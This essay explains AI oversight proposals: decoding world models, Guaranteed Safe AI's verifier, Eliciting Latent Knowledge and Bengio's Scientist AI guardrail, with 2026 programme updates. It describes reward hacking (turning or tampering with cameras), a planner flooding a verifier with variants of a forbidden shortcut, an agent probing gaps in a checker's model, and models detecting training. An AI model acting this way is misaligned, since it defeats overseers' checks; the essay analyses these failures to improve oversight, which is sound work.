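A computer could look for harmful plans in programs or search trees that are too long for people to check easily. Under a 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, an AI could carry out a plan only after a program had checked the plan's consequences in a world model that people can read. This check can stop a harmful plan without anyone knowing the agent's goal, but only if the world model includes the harm. Two related proposals use world models differently. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, proposes decoding an advanced AI's own world model and using its concepts to give the AI a better goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but has no goals.

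### Decoding a model in order to set a goal

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit an advanced AI's world model while its plans and values stay hidden. He argues that these tools would be enough to make the AI safe, because developers could use them to give it goals defined in terms of the abstract things people care about. For example, a designer can reward the office robot for camera images that show no broken vase, but the robot could earn that reward by turning its camera away. If the designer could find the concept "broken vase" in the robot's world model, the reward could depend on the vase itself.

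Ruthenis describes three ways to use the decoded concepts. Developers could retrain the existing AI to aim at them. They could keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, which would discard any unwanted goals the old AI had formed. Or they could hand-write a planner that searches the world model. In the office example, developers using any of these methods would set c, the penalty attached to the vase, instead of discovering it.

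He also argues that the world model is the easiest part of an advanced AI to decode. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the world makes some summaries efficient, so different minds should arrive at similar concepts, such as "tree". Many parts of an AI also have to look things up in its world model, so the model should tend towards a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read all the concepts at once. An AI's rules of thumb don't need a shared format, so people would have to decode them one by one. Its plans might share a format, but that format could be more complicated and differ from one AI to the next.

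Ruthenis admits that the evidence is mixed. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its statements about the tower changed to match, but its statements about Rome didn't mention the tower. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Ruthenis expects more capable AIs to develop a unified world model, because their plans may depend on facts from any domain. But the Sokoban agent DRC plans fairly well without a unified model. Its world model is partial and mixed in with its planner.

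One reader of the post objected that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes would act very differently. Ruthenis replied that he doesn't infer an AI's goals from its concepts, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips. He would use the decoded model to aim a system at a goal. This answers the objection, but it also means the proposal does little to help an overseer predict what an existing agent will do if nobody has re-aimed it.

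The world model may also lack the concept the designer is looking for. Another reader pointed out that a model may contain several rough versions of one human concept and leave out others, depending on how the AI was trained. Ruthenis agrees that an AI learns only what it has a use for, and gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores planes in the sky. A robot that was never penalized for breaking vases could likewise have dropped vases from its model, leaving the designer no vase concept to refer to. He concedes that "human values" may be too muddled to find, but expects simpler targets, such as carrying out instructions as intended, to be more concrete.

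### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would leave the AI alone and control what it is allowed to do. Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which predicts how the AI's output would affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the output meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

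Nothing the AI produces takes effect unless the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the world model readable rather than the AI's policy, because the model may be much simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. People have to understand the world model, the specification and the code that checks the proof, but they don't have to read the proof, since a few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length.

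The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A learned black-box simulator, like those of the Atari agents, is at level 1. A program written by a language model could reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

### Checking one delivery

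Suppose the office's specification limits the chance of breaking something or hurting someone to 1% per delivery. The check could go like this:

1. The robot submits the short route. According to the world model, this has a 10% chance of breaking the vase, so the verifier rejects it.
2. The robot submits the long route, which passes no vase but does pass somebody's desk. The model doesn't try to predict whether she will step into the corridor. It lists both possibilities, with a collision risk of 0 if she stays at her desk and 0.2% if she steps out. The verifier uses the higher figure.
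3. The verifier allows for errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most 0.1% per step, the model is right for all seven steps with a probability of at least 0.999⁷, or 99.3%. Adding the remaining 0.7% to the 0.2% gives a total risk of at most 0.9%.
4. This is below 1%, so the verifier approves the long route and the robot sets off.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend listing possible behaviours, as in step 2, because people may be too complex for any model to be both readable and accurate. This can make the verifier too cautious. If the list also included her throwing herself in front of the robot, the verifier would have to reject the route, however unlikely she was to do it.

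The verifier didn't need to know c or how the robot searches. The robot can carry out only what the verifier has approved, so an overseer who reads the approved plan can also forecast the robot's actions well. But an agent that replans after every step needs a new approval each time, unless the verifier has approved its whole policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an approval could last for a limited period, after which the system has to pass verification again or move to a safe state.

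### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee concerns the model, and extends to the world only as far as the two match. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Chance of a model error per step | 7 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
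|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

So a long plan needs an extremely accurate model. ε is also hard to know. If somebody had moved the vase into the long corridor that morning, the verifier would have approved the long route with a valid proof. A rule missing from the model has the same effect, and tests on random games can easily fail to reveal the omission.

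The agent's own search can make this worse. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If a planner benefits from a forbidden shortcut and submits 1,000 versions of it, the verifier has a 63% chance of approving at least one, assuming its errors are independent. The planner doesn't have to intend harm. The agent trained inside a model of Doom found ways to make fireballs disappear only because doing so raised its score.

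Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, though this weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. The third reply seems right to me, and it is a real advantage because outsiders can dispute assumptions they can read. The second is weaker because it implies that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, but not that people could read it.

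The paper also recommends checking for signs of model error while the system runs and keeping a backup controller ready to take over, because switching the system off is not always safe, for instance when it is driving a car.

Writing the specification may be as hard as building the model. It is easy to define "breaks nothing" in an office but hard to define "gives no harmful advice". A simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once an AI optimises for that measure. The approach should therefore work first where the relevant part of the world is small. One of the paper's eight examples is translating software from the programming language C to Rust, where the world model covers only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another, stabilising the climate, would require a model of how the climate responds to each intervention.

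### The diamond and the camera

People who write a world model by hand can include only what they know. An AI's learned model may contain much more, but people would need a way to extract it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of a diamond in a vault. Developers train a model to predict what the vault's cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to pictures in which the diamond looks safe. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others tamper with the cameras so that it still appears to be there after a thief has taken it. The prediction model may represent the tampering, since that affects what the cameras will show, but the predicted pictures don't reveal it.

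An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer. But it could learn to answer in two ways:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer based on what the model represents | Answer a person would give from the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it | empty stand | no | no |
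| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | diamond | no | yes |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, both ways score perfectly, and nobody can tell which one the model has learned. Adding examples of tampering helps only with the kinds that people can detect. If people label a case like the last row from the pictures alone, they reward the wrong answer. The discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, includes an argument that predicting people's labels may also be easier to learn than working out the true state of the vault.

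Cotra explains there that people need to understand only the outcome. A thief might use technology that nobody understands, but the system should still report that the diamond is gone. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that looks for predictions that arise in an unusual way inside the model. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem precisely, using diagrams of how an agent's decisions and goals depend on its surroundings.

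The problem affects verification too. If the specification requires the cameras to show the diamond, the verifier will approve the theft with the photograph. The specification has to refer to the diamond itself, so people must either build a model that covers every way of stealing it or find the diamond in a model that an AI has learned. Ruthenis counts solving this problem among the benefits of a decoded world model, but the problem is also much of the reason that decoding is hard.

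### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a "Scientist AI" that reports what it predicts and has no reason to mislead anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that this system would be safe. The core of Scientist AI is a "Predictor", which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

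Two features of the training should keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, measurements, proofs and program outputs enter the training data as facts, while everything else enters as a record that somebody said it. The Predictor therefore has to explain why people write threats or flattery instead of learning to write them. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A Brazil player who predicts that his team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. The Predictor's answers could also affect events, but training compares them only with a fixed set of data, so steering events would earn it no reward.

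A separate program uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm at 30%, so the program withholds it. Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk as a difference in log-odds:

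log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

where p is the probability of harm with the answer and q is the probability without it. If q were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7. For a question about the weather it would be close to zero. The same check works for actions that another AI proposes.

The case for safety rests on a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, before training has favoured any of them. C is the factor by which training might increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but don't measure them.

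They expect R to be small because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a disaster requires ten underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of happening, all ten will happen together one time in ten billion. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and a single false belief, such as that a certain toxin is harmless, could cause all ten. The bound doesn't cover mistakes due to a lack of data, or people who misuse a correct answer. It also compares the Predictor with the best conclusions from its data, which may miss a hazard. So this proposal, like Guaranteed Safe AI, depends on how well its model matches the world.

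Bengio and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the vault problem. Because the data separate facts from claims, a user can ask whether the diamond is there rather than what a person would say about it. Another component, the "Explainer", must state the reasons for a prediction in words, and the Predictor assigns each reason a probability. They acknowledge that the Predictor might still hold beliefs it can't express in words. They specify what sorting the data into facts and claims must achieve, but they don't yet provide an algorithm that does it.

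### The checker's model and the agent's own

A model that people build to check an agent is different from the one the agent plans with. The checker's model forecasts the outcome of a given plan, but it doesn't show what the agent expects to happen or is trying to achieve.

Imagine three robots that all submit the short route past the vase. The first has an outdated map that doesn't show the vase. The second knows about the vase but loses no reward for breaking it, and the third earns a reward for breaking it. The checker's model gives all three plans the same 10% risk, and the verifier rejects them all. But the robots will differ in what they do next. If the first robot also loses reward for breakages, it will avoid the vase once someone corrects its map. The second will take the best route that the verifier allows. The third has a reason to keep looking for a way to break the vase that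 the checker's model doesn't cover.

The first robot's mistake would be visible in its model. Telling the other two apart would require information about their goals, which their models needn't contain, so recovering those models from the robots' behaviour wouldn't help either. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that forbids an AI from giving advice it "believes" to be harmful. They point out that checking compliance would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

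An overseer could also ask a Scientist AI what a robot intends. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a Scientist AI serving as a guardrail for another AI would examine that system's actions, responses and history. It would therefore infer the robot's intentions from evidence, and the same history can fit several intentions.

### Progress by late 2026

The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped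 selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help to prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems. These changes move the programme from approving an AI's plans towards verifying the code that AI writes, which needs a much smaller world model.

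As a precedent for verified code, Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. ARIA has less evidence that verification works for plans in the physical world. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but ARIA gives no figures for how accurate the models are or how many bad plans they would stop.

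LawZero is also at an early stage, though it is well funded. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will help pay for a Berlin office and computing in Canada (LawZero, 2026; Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. When it published its safety argument in July, the experiments to test the argument's assumptions were still proposals.

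LawZero's *Research* describes one experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to notice that it is in training, which would make its good behaviour during training weaker evidence of how it will behave later. This is a reason to want a predictor without goals, but the experiment did not test such a predictor.

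Guards for language-model agents, such as SeerGuard, come closest to a measured demonstration. They provide no proofs, and their error rates are far higher than Dalrymple and colleagues envision.
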